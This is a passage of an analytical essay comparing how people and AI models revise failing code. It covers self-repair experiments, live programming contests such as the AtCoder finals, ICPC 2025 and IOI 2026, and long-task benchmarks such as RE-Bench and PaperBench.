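| Interview | 19.33% | 45.67% |
| Competition | 3.67% | 14.67% |
| Overall | 33.30% | 52.60% |

Human explanations raised the overall success rate by a factor of 1.58. The factor was about 1.5 on introductory problems and 4 on competition problems, though most repairs of competition programs still failed. GPT-4 wrote the corrected programs in both conditions, so the difference must come from the explanations.

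Olausson and colleagues read all 160 explanations and counted how many had certain features:

| Feature | GPT-4 (of 80) | People (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously inaccurate | 32 | 7 |
| Suggests a small change | 54 | 42 |
| Suggests a large change | 18 | 23 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 0 | 7 |

A small change might be a different condition on one line, and a large one treating the task as a different kind of mathematical problem. Only two human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so participants weren't simply writing the answer for GPT-4 to copy.

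The difference in accuracy could explain most of the gain. If inaccurate explanations never led to a working program, accurate ones must have done so about 56% of the time for GPT-4 (33.3% divided by 48/80) and 58% for people (52.6% divided by 73/80). That assumption is too strong, because GPT-4 could have ignored a wrong explanation and fixed the bug anyway. The researchers also judged accuracy only at a glance. Still, the calculation suggests that GPT-4's accurate explanations may have been nearly as useful as people's, but far less common.

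The other differences matter less. People seem more willing to suggest large changes, but among the explanations that looked correct, 29% of those by people and 27% of those by GPT-4 did so. Seven human explanations included phrases such as "unsure" or "it appears", whereas GPT-4 never expressed doubt, even though 32 of its explanations were clearly wrong. Olausson and colleagues think that expressing doubt contributed to the better repairs. It may have, but its direct effect can't have been large, because fewer than one in ten human explanations included it.

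The experiment didn't record how long people spent on each bug, so it can't show whether their help was worth the time. It also used the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Patching or starting again

Once programmers have a diagnosis, they can patch the program or start again. Patching is the obvious choice when the plan is sound and one line is wrong, but for a model it often isn't much easier than starting again. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solve the DebugBench problems from scratch, and found that fixing a planted syntax or reference error was generally easier than writing the whole program. Fixing a logic error, or several errors at once, could be as hard as writing the program or harder.

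A model can write a new program in seconds, while a person who throws one away may lose an hour's work. People therefore have more reason than models to keep patching a faulty program.

Olausson and colleagues measured this trade-off for GPT-4 on 300 APPS tasks. Writing ten first drafts and repairing each one once solved 1.05 times as many tasks as 20 fresh samples. Writing two first drafts and repairing each one ten times solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh samples. It was better to write many first drafts, one of which might be close to correct, than to repair a few drafts many times.

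In a fixed loop, the experimenters can program the software to switch plans when repairs keep failing. *Blueprint2Code* describes a system in which a model prepares several plans and the software moves to the next-best one after five failed repairs. A programmer can switch more flexibly, for example by dropping a plan after one failure if the error shows that it could never work.

The way a model makes its edit also affects the result. In the experiment without tests, when Flash-Lite started from a correct program, it broke the program 29.3% of the time if it replaced one snippet at a time and 16.5% of the time if it rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets the model keep the logic consistent, while a local change may need a matching change elsewhere.

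### Results with newer models

Olausson and colleagues found that self-repair often gave weaker models no advantage over resampling. More recent models benefit more from error messages. All seven models in Arimbur's study improved with revision, including the smallest. On MBPP, a set of 257 short Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.8% to 93.8% in four revisions, and the first revision accounted for 23 of the 30 points.

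Arimbur compared revision with resampling only on HumanEval, so some of that gain may come from extra tries. On HumanEval, revision beat resampling for only two of the four models. Its largest lead was about six tasks, for Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%).

*A-ProS* used harder problems. Of its 367 tasks, 167 came from the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and 200 were moderately difficult problems from Codeforces. GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote the programs, software submitted them to the Codeforces judge, and another model analysed each failure and suggested a fix.

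| Model writing the programs | Accepted at first | Accepted after three revisions | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 (4%) | 31 to 38 (8% to 10%) | 5% to 7% |
| GPT-5 | 39 (11%) | 85 to 90 (23% to 25%) | 14% to 16% |

The ranges cover three critic models, of which DeepSeek-R1 was the most effective. Even with GPT-5, about three-quarters of the problems remained unsolved. The gains come partly from the critic, so they aren't the result of self-repair alone.

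*A-ProS* includes a control on 47 of the problems, in which the models revised without a record of the earlier conversation. With the full conversation, they repeated the same error about a third as often but solved only four or five more problems (8.5 to 10.6 percentage points). The control also doesn't show how many problems GPT-5 would have solved with four fresh samples, so the share of its gain that came from feedback is unknown.

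*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), by contrast, found that showing models all their earlier attempts, instead of only the latest critique, didn't improve the recovery rate. On competition problems from APPS, it lowered the rate by 7.5 points. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks, in Python and Java, with up to ten revisions.

Both studies used contest problems, so task difficulty can't easily explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that the critic in *A-ProS* was usually a different kind of model from the one writing the code, so the conversation contained ideas the coding model hadn't produced. The disagreement could also be due to chance, because the control was small. A record of past failures can apparently either steer a model away from a bad idea or keep it focused on that idea.

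*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* also found that recovery depended mostly on the task. Each model had several first drafts per task, and a failed draft was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the others had passed than if all of them had failed. Revision therefore worked mainly on tasks that the model could also have solved by generating more first drafts.

### Why the gains flatten

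Most of the benefit comes early. Adding up Arimbur's HumanEval results for all seven models shows how quickly the success rate falls:

| Revision | Programs still failing | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe this fall with a formula:

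*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *E*(*t*) is how effective attempt *t* is, *E*₀ is the starting level, and *λ* is how fast effectiveness declines. They tested 18 models on HumanEval. For Llama 3.1 8B, *λ* was 1.11, so each attempt was about a third as effective as the one before. They write that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at first and the rest almost immediately, so there was no curve to fit.

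However, a falling success rate doesn't prove that a model is losing ability. Suppose a model has 80 failed programs, and in each round it has an even chance of fixing each of 40 of them and no chance of fixing the others. On average, it fixes 20 of 80 in the first round, 10 of 60 in the second and 5 of 50 in the third. The model is as good as it was at the start, but its success rate falls from 25% to 17% to 10% because a smaller share of the remaining programs is fixable.

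Restarting the conversation can help separate these explanations. Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts per task, either all in one conversation or with a restart partway through that erased everything except the original problem. If the remaining tasks were just too hard, restarting would make no difference. All nine models solved more tasks when the restart came at the point where the formula predicted an 80% loss of effectiveness. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.7%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 84.1% to 90.2%.

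Two of the nine models improved by only one task, and restarting earlier slightly lowered two models' scores. Even so, the larger gains suggest that some failures persisted because the model was still working from a bad program.

The clearest sign of this is repetition. GPT-4 submitted the same wrong answer three times on the `monitors` task, and *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* shows that such repetition is common. About 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed exactly the same for ten attempts, and about 49% did when the prompt included the full history. These figures combine all three models, so GPT-4, by far the oldest, may account for a disproportionate number of the repeats.

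Models also get stuck because the error message contains too little information. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 through five revisions on three benchmarks. Of the programs that still failed, 79% to 100%, depending on the benchmark, ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. Error messages for this kind of failure give the least information about where the fault is.

To give the models more to work with, Adnan and Kuhn added the values of the variables to the failed program as comments beside each line. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, this cut exact resubmissions from 28% to 8%. They compared the method with fresh samples on the cases that ordinary revision had failed to solve, allowing up to six programs per case either way:

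| Benchmark | Unsolved cases | Solved with variable values | Solved with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 (29%) | 227 (22%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 (53%) | 20 (50%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 (5%) | 29 (6%) |

The abstract gives 26.7% for the 299 cases, but the counts for the four models support the higher figure. Each run with variable values also began with a new program, which passed about 9.5% of the time on BigCodeBench, so the extra information accounts for only part of the 299.

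On BigCodeBench, variable values had the greatest advantage over fresh samples with the larger models. Fresh samples solved 26% of the smallest model's unsolved cases and 16% of the largest model's, while variable values solved 29% and 27%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it gets new information.

The values didn't help on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. In 28% of the unsolved cases, the program passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, so the software had no failing run to show. But the values didn't help with the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that contest programs usually fail because the whole approach is wrong, in which case the values accurately show a program carrying out the wrong plan. They didn't classify the failures, so this remains a hypothesis.

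People's gains from repeated revision may not level off as models' do. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, graduate students' first four revisions solved 14%, 25%, 7% and 20% of the tasks still unsolved at each point, compared with 16%, 3%, 13% and 0% for GPT-4. The samples are small, and the students often started from rough drafts, which would take a few rounds to finish. But there is no sign that the students' fourth revision was less useful than their first.

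### Whether people still give better feedback

Human explanations clearly beat GPT-4's in 2023. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared people with a newer automated method in web development. When a web page fails a test, a developer usually opens it in a browser, clicks on things and looks at what happens. WatchPoint imitates this. After a failure, a language model writes one script that inspects the page in a browser and another that checks the files and the server. The coding model then gets the test errors and the scripts' measurements, such as the current value of a layout setting, and tries again.

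In an earlier version, a model interpreted the measurements before passing them on. On a calculator project, it reported a page title and server errors that didn't exist, and the number of tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 11 of 20 to 4. Yang and colleagues therefore passed on only the measurements. Inaccurate explanations had also been GPT-4's main weakness in Olausson and colleagues' experiment.

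The WatchPoint test used 28 web projects, each with 20 tasks to complete in order. The coding model, MiniMax M2.7, had two attempts at each task, and a project ended when the model failed a task twice. With WatchPoint, the model passed 57.6% of the tasks it had first failed (38 of 66). With test errors alone, it passed 45.1%, which is consistent with 23 of 51. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 31 percentage points, so WatchPoint may not have helped.

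Two graduate students then took WatchPoint's place on five simple projects. They looked at the running page and wrote comments in their own words, which the coding model used for its second attempt. It recovered 44% of the failed tasks with one student's comments and 62% with the other's. Given the rule for ending projects, these rates imply 4 of 9 tasks and 8 of 13. The rates also seem to include a project whose page neither student could open because of a network problem.

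The comparison is fairer on the four projects that both students could open. The coding model completed 25 of the 80 tasks with test errors alone, 33 with WatchPoint, 28 with one student and 33 with the other. Even these totals are fragile, because one early recovery can unlock many later tasks, as one did for eight tasks in another project.

The students' results differed mainly because one wrote more specific comments. That student described faults such as a bar that wasn't stacked at the bottom of the page, while the other sometimes wrote comments like "I think it's fine", which gave the model nothing to act on. WatchPoint's measurements were never vague, but the more specific student beat it on two projects where layout mattered, perhaps because layout faults are easier to describe in words than to measure.

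WatchPoint therefore did about as well as two students on a few simple web pages. Experienced web developers might have done better. WatchPoint succeeded by collecting facts and leaving the diagnosis to the coding model, so the result doesn't show that models diagnose bugs as well as people.

A stronger coding model may not need help beyond test errors. GLM-5 completed 44.5% of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks with test errors alone, and 37.7% when GPT-5.4 supplied WatchPoint's measurements. In some cases the scripts had inspected the wrong address, and in others GLM-5 responded to a real symptom by changing code that worked. The drop is within the normal variation between runs, so the measurements may not have caused it. The students didn't work with GLM-5, so it is unknown whether human comments would have helped the model.

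Giving feedback also differs from revising one's own code. The people who helped GPT-4 and MiniMax had to understand a program the model had written, explain the problem in words, and rely on the model to make the right edit. A programmer working alone already knows what each line was meant to do, and can try a half-formed idea without explaining it to anyone. A person who gives mediocre feedback may therefore still be good at fixing their own programs.

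## Live contests under the same clock and the same judge

In a live programming contest, people and models get the same new problems at about the same time, revise their own code, and submit it to the same judge, the software that tests and scores each program. This avoids the memorised solutions and guessed times that weaken rankings worked out afterwards.

Human contestants also have good reasons to try hard. AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, invites some of the world's best competitive programmers to its annual World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In 2026 it offered a million yen to the winner of each of two divisions, and another 600,000 yen to a winner who also beat OpenAI's entry. But a contest has few problems, sometimes only one, so one win is weak evidence of how the same entrants would do on other problems.

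### What a submission reveals

On a pass-or-fail problem, a program has to answer every hidden test correctly within a time limit, so a nearly correct program gets the same verdict as one that fails every test.

On an optimisation problem, such as planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans, finding the best answer would take far too long, so contestants look for a good one. Every valid program gets a score. A programmer can change one thing, see whether the score rises, keep or undo the change, and continue until time runs out. Optimisation problems therefore provide much more feedback for trial and error.

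AtCoder's heuristic division sets a single optimisation problem. (A heuristic is a method that finds good answers without guaranteeing the best one.) Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants could resubmit without penalty but had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder took each contestant's last submission that had compiled and ran it on a larger set of inputs, none of which had counted towards the provisional ranking.

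The new inputs penalise anyone who has tuned a program to the earlier ones. Contestants also have to be careful near the end, because their last submission counts even if an earlier one was better.

The five-minute wait limits an entrant to about 120 provisional scores in ten hours, however fast it writes code. That rules out gains like the one o1-ioi made on problems from the IOI, the olympiad for school students, when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem. The wait doesn't limit private testing, because contestants can make up their own inputs and score their programs on them before submitting.

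### Dębiak's late win in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the ten-hour heuristic final. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and used to work at OpenAI, won by about 9.5%. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* reports 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model. The model, which heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes as comparable to OpenAI's o3, finished ahead of all the other human finalists.

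OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour contest, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up again before Dębiak overtook it at the last moment.

As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the model led early and a person led at the end. In Tokyo, however, only one person finished ahead of the model, and ten hours weren't enough for the other experts to catch up. The model might well have won if the contest had been a little shorter. Whether and when people overtake a model depends heavily on who they are.

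### ALE-Agent's win in a four-hour contest

Five months later, on 14 December 2025, an AI agent won a regular AtCoder contest. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered its ALE-Agent in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (AHC058), and the agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants. Each program had to plan production over 500 steps by choosing which machines to upgrade and in what order. Some machines made apples, and others built those machines.

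ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, which was half the contest. Its first submission put it first in the provisional ranking. It then traded places with yosupo, who finished second, before regaining the lead about two and a half hours into the contest and keeping it.

ALE-Agent found its solution by having two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, write several programs at once. It summarised the results as lessons, which it used when generating the next programs. It called the two models 4,773 times in four hours, or about 20 times a minute. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees.

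The winning program first built a plan with a greedy method, which takes whichever next step looks best. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, but sometimes accepts one that hurts so the search doesn't get stuck. The contest's organisers had expected a similar combination. ALE-Agent's version also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which helped it move on from plans that no small change could improve. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, thinks this gave it the advantage.

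Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly because a good greedy method required insight from experiments. ALE-Agent's logs didn't contain that insight, and Nochide judged that people were still better at the greedy part. Nochide thought the agent's advantage came from an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. If so, the win shows that an agent can make up for weaker analysis by testing far more ideas than a person could.

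ALE-Agent didn't usually do this well. Its results across AtCoder's heuristic contests correspond to a rating of 2592, which would put it 66th among active users. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that an earlier version came 21st in a field of more than 1,000 people.

### OpenAI's heuristic win in 2026

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder heuristic final in July 2026 and won easily. Understanding AI reports that the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help the human contestants, and that the contest ran over two days. Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed how uncertain this was.

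In 2025, the best human finalist overtook OpenAI's model within ten hours. If Dębiak's guess is right, people might still have caught up in 2026, but only long after the contest ended. One expert's estimate for one problem isn't enough to tell how quickly the crossover is moving, but the change within a year was clearly large.

### First submissions and revisions at the ICPC

Pass-or-fail contests record whether each submission was right, so they allow a more direct comparison of first answers with revised ones. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, a contest for university students, 139 teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems, with one computer per team. The contest ranked teams by problems solved and broke ties by time. A wrong submission added 20 minutes to a team's time if the team later solved the problem, and otherwise had no penalty.

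OpenAI's system got the same problem document and five hours as the human teams, and an official ICPC judge tested its programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). It solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the system's first submission was correct on 11 of them and that the hardest took nine.

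The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) lists every team's submissions. The table compares OpenAI with the four teams that won gold medals:

| Entrant | Solved | Solved by first submission | Submissions | Submissions per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 11 | 20 | 1.7 |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 4 | 21 | 1.9 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 3 | 18 | 1.8 |
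| Tsinghua University | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1.7 |

Revision decided the order of the top two human teams. Tokyo would have beaten St. Petersburg by nine problems to four if only first submissions had counted. But St. Petersburg solved seven more problems after at least one failed submission on each, while Tokyo solved one more that way, so St. Petersburg finished ahead by 11 to 10. Together, the 139 teams used 1,877 submissions to solve 887 problems, or about 2.1 per solved problem.

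OpenAI led every team both on first submissions and at the end, so the 2024 crossover didn't recur. Revising reduced St. Petersburg's deficit from seven problems to one, but OpenAI had only one problem left to solve after its first submissions.

The models' first submissions had already been tested. Willison also quotes OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, who confirmed that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. Two models wrote candidate programs, and one of them chose which to submit. The student teams could test their programs too, but the three members of each team had to share one computer.

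Repeated attempts didn't always succeed. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign team made 16 submissions on Problem G and the ETH Zürich team made 13 on Problem B, but neither solved its problem. OpenAI's system solved its hardest problem after eight failures, but neither source explains whether it learned from the verdicts or just had enough different ideas to try.

Google also took part with a version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model. The model started ten minutes late and solved 10 of the 12 problems, eight of them within 45 minutes, according to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025). It would have placed second among the university teams. It solved Problem C within half an hour. None of the 139 teams solved that problem, and together they made only four submissions on it. St. Petersburg solved both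 problems that Gemini missed.

Lin and Cheng write that Gemini revises its work by having several agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then improve their solutions using what all of them have tried. Lin and Cheng don't report the number of submissions, so Gemini can't be added to the table. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but didn't check the system that produced them.

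Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gives 15 to 20 November 2026 as the dates of the next World Finals. As of early December 2026, no results for an AI entry appear to be public.

### Hours of failed attempts in the 2026 algorithm final

The day after its heuristic win in July 2026, OpenAI also won AtCoder's algorithm final, which consists of pass-or-fail problems. According to Understanding AI, the contest lasted seven hours and had 12 human finalists. (AtCoder's own rules page doesn't give a length.)

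The five problems, A to E, were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, the judge returned full results during the contest, and each wrong attempt added a five-minute penalty that mattered only in a tie. OpenAI solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the runner-up scored 4,300 and that no human finalist solved C or E, so the runner-up must have solved A, B and D.

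OpenAI's system solved A, B and C quickly but made several failed attempts at D and E. Both were still unsolved after two hours, when no human finalist had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours, and E later. Dębiak commented that AI was no longer limited to either finding a correct solution quickly or being completely helpless.

That is a clear change from GPT-4, which stopped improving after a few revisions in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The change doesn't show how much the system learned from its failed submissions, because longer reasoning or more candidates may also have helped. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and ran inside a small program that let it use more computing power during the contest. He said OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

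People and models also found different problems hard. No finalist solved C during the contest, although OpenAI's system solved it in less than an hour. The human runner-up solved D, which took the system about three hours.

### How GenCorrect uses its 50 submissions

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report separate scores for single answers and for each round of revision. The team, from the chip company NVIDIA, trained two models for programming contests, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and Ultra-CC with 550 billion.

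Both models were tested on the six problems of IOI 2025, which had been removed from the training data. Each problem is worth 100 points, split among its subtasks.

Nano-CC's average score with a single answer per problem rose from 130 points to 280 after it trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, some of which showed how to improve an earlier program. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each fully correct program it wrote, raised the score to 291.

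Ficek and colleagues then applied GenCorrect, a fixed loop of five rounds that uses the 50 submissions the IOI allows for each problem. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs in parallel. In the first round it sees only the problem. In later rounds it also sees some earlier programs and their scores.
2. Software discards programs that don't compile and picks ten that differ from one another. Starting from one program, it repeatedly adds the candidate that is least similar to any it has already picked. It then sorts all the candidates into ten groups around these, and takes the most complete-looking program from each group.
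3. The software submits those ten programs, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. The software updates its record of the best score on each subtask and selects earlier programs to show the model in the next round. They include the round's highest scorer and programs that do well on subtasks where points are still missing.

The rule for adding a program in the second step is

*c*ₙₑₓₜ = the *c* outside *C* with the largest value of min over *z* in *C* of [1 − sim(*c*, *z*)]

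where *C* is the set of programs picked so far and sim(*c*, *z*) measures how much code two programs have in common. The record of best scores follows

*A*ᵣ(*t*) = max(*A*ᵣ₋₁(*t*), best score on subtask *t* in round *r*)

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and the best scores so far are 20, 30 and 10. Under the next prompt, the model must choose one subtask that still lacks full marks, here the third. It may reuse parts of the earlier programs or start again, so GenCorrect combines revision with resampling. The feedback consists of scores, without error messages or failed test cases.

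These are the average scores on IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3 points:

| Method | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, round 1 (10 submissions) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, round 5 (50 submissions) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 independent answers, all scored | 461 | 505 |

GenCorrect added 177 points to Nano-CC's single-answer score, but about 70 came in the first round, before the model saw any feedback. The other 108 came over the next four rounds, when the model received feedback but also made 40 more submissions. Ficek and colleagues don't report what 50 submissions chosen from programs written without feedback would have scored, so the effect of the feedback is unknown.

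The last row suggests that the models would have done about as well as with GenCorrect if the judge had scored all 200 independent answers and counted each subtask at its best score. Feedback therefore didn't clearly lead the models to solutions they couldn't have found by resampling. GenCorrect used only a quarter as many submissions, which matters in a contest that allows 50, but it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem.

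Ultra-CC also overtook Nano-CC, going from 17 points behind after the first round to 34 ahead after the fifth. Ficek and colleagues suggest that Ultra-CC had better candidates to choose from and made better use of feedback.

On the ICPC 2025 problems, GenCorrect helped much less. Nano-CC's solved problems rose from 8.6 to 9.4 and Ultra-CC's from 9.0 to 9.6, and Ultra-CC gained nothing after the second round. Ficek and colleagues think a pass-or-fail verdict gives the models too little information. This fits Adnan and Kuhn's calculation that a failed verdict usually provides far less than one bit. But the unsolved problems may also have been too hard for these models, and partial progress on them would have earned no points.

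### Beating the best contestant at IOI 2026

Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during IOI 2026 in Tashkent, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI system ranked behind five of the 330 contestants a year earlier.

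The system followed the contestants' rules. It had two five-hour sessions with three problems each, and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one per minute. It had no internet access but could run code locally. The IOI didn't supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

For the last round, the team changed GenCorrect to write 1,000 candidate programs per problem instead of 200. The model also wrote programs that generated test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid, until it had 100 valid inputs. The software ran every candidate on these inputs, ranked the candidates with a scoring program the model had written, and submitted the top ten.

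After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of GenCorrect on the same problems five times. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 points and averaged 521.72. The average is higher than the best contestant's score, but at least one run would have fallen just short. The range also includes the live score, so the changes to the last round may have made no difference. A margin of 37 points on six problems is convincing evidence that the system can match the best contestants, but it is less certain that it would beat them every year.

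### What the shared rules left unequal

The judge treats every entrant alike, but it doesn't control what happens before a submission. At IOI 2026, NVIDIA's system could write up to 1,800 programs for each problem and submit 50 of them. Human contestants can also make 50 submissions, but they have to write each program themselves. The submission limit therefore caps how often the system can use the judge, but not how many ideas it can try.

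Ficek and colleagues accepted a weaker model so that they could generate enough candidate programs within the time limit. They stored the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered its single-answer score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast.

Local testing was also unequal in practice. In the last round, the system could run 1,000 candidate programs on 100 inputs each, or 100,000 test runs per problem. Contestants can also test before they submit, but only the few programs they have time to write.

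The difference in computing power was larger still. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 GB300 chips, among the company's most powerful, or up to 7,600 chip-hours over the two sessions. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the people and the system didn't have equal resources. ALE-Agent was far cheaper, but it still cost $1,300 for four hours, or about $325 an hour. heise online reports that everyone at the 2025 AtCoder final worked on identical hardware, but that can hardly include the computers that ran OpenAI's model. Matching budgets by cost would have left each of these systems with fewer attempts, and the results don't show how many attempts each could have lost and still won.

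People also get tired. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions, according to heise online, and described himself as "barely alive" after the 2025 match. He still overtook the model at the end, and might have done so sooner if he had been rested. The 2026 heuristic final allowed no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, which gave people a chance to sleep. If entrants could keep working during the break, OpenAI's agent had up to ten more hours to work than a finalist who went to bed.

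## Tasks that take hours, and how scores grow with time

When a task takes hours, counting submissions isn't very informative, because people and agents both run their code privately as often as they like. Researchers who study long tasks therefore save each side's work at several points, score every version and plot the scores against time. The crossover is then the hour at which the two curves meet, rather than a revision number as in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

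### Reading the curves

The vertical gap between two curves is one side's lead in score after a given number of hours, and the horizontal gap is the extra time the other side needs to reach the same score.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures a horizontal gap, although both groups were people working with a model. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. A horizontal gap can be large even when the scores are close, because gaining the last point or two may take hours if the curve is nearly flat.

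When the curves cross, the side that was behind is improving faster. Their shape after that point matters at least as much as when they cross. The new leader stays only slightly ahead if both curves soon flatten, but the gap keeps growing if only the overtaken side's curve does.

### RE-Bench, from two hours to 32

The best-known comparison of this kind is *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, which METR published in November 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine learning engineering, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster. Each is meant to take an expert about eight hours. On most of them, people and agents can use a scoring function to check their solution as they improve it.

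With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as much as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, they scored about twice as much as the best agents.

The ratios depend on where the scale starts. RE-Bench gives 0 to the program that everyone starts with and 1 to a strong reference solution. Four times the experts' score could therefore mean 0.4 against 0.1, or 0.04 against 0.01. Which side scores higher at each time budget is easier to interpret than the ratio.

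Wijk and colleagues estimated scores for longer time budgets by combining shorter runs and keeping the best result. No expert worked on a task for 32 hours, so the score for 32 hours of human work came from the best of four eight-hour attempts. For example, if four experts scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 after eight hours each, the curve would show their average, 0.55, at eight hours. At 16 hours it would show 0.77, the average of the better score from each of the six possible pairs, and at 32 hours it would show 1.0, the best of the four scores.

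Combining runs this way is a form of resampling, like pass@*k*. The human curve rises beyond eight hours because different experts had different ideas and some did much better than others. One expert working for 32 hours could build on earlier results, but might also get stuck or tired. The agents' runs were even shorter, so much of their curve also came from resampling. RE-Bench's 32-hour result compares groups of attempts, so it can't show how much either side would gain from continuing a single attempt.

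The two-hour result has a different weakness. The experts had eight hours to work, so they had little reason to have a good solution ready after two, and they might have planned differently with a two-hour limit.

### PaperBench and a model that stalled after an hour

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested people and a model on longer continuous work. They had to replicate a machine learning paper by writing all the code and running the experiments, without looking at the original authors' code.

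Each of the 20 papers has a rubric that breaks the replication into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. A requirement might be that the code contains a certain method or that a result matches the paper's. A language model checks each requirement, and the score is the weighted share that the submission meets. Neither people nor models saw the rubric. They could run their code and compare its results with the paper's, but unlike in RE-Bench, they had no running score.

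For the human comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people independently attempted each of four papers. After a week, only the best of the three continued, working part-time for up to three more weeks. OpenAI's o1 worked for 36 hours, using software that prevented it from finishing early. The researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

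o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers for which the human attempt lasted 48 hours, they reached 41.4% and o1 reached 26.6%.

Across all 20 papers, o1's average score rose only from 24.4% with a 12-hour limit to 26.0% with a 36-hour limit. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't then work out how to improve its submission.

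The rules favoured the people in several ways. Their score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average of three runs. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about. They could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the 41.4% shows what experts could do with AI assistance and isn't strictly a human baseline. These advantages could have made the human lead larger or the crossover earlier, but they can't explain why o1's score levelled off.

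### How METR measures a time horizon

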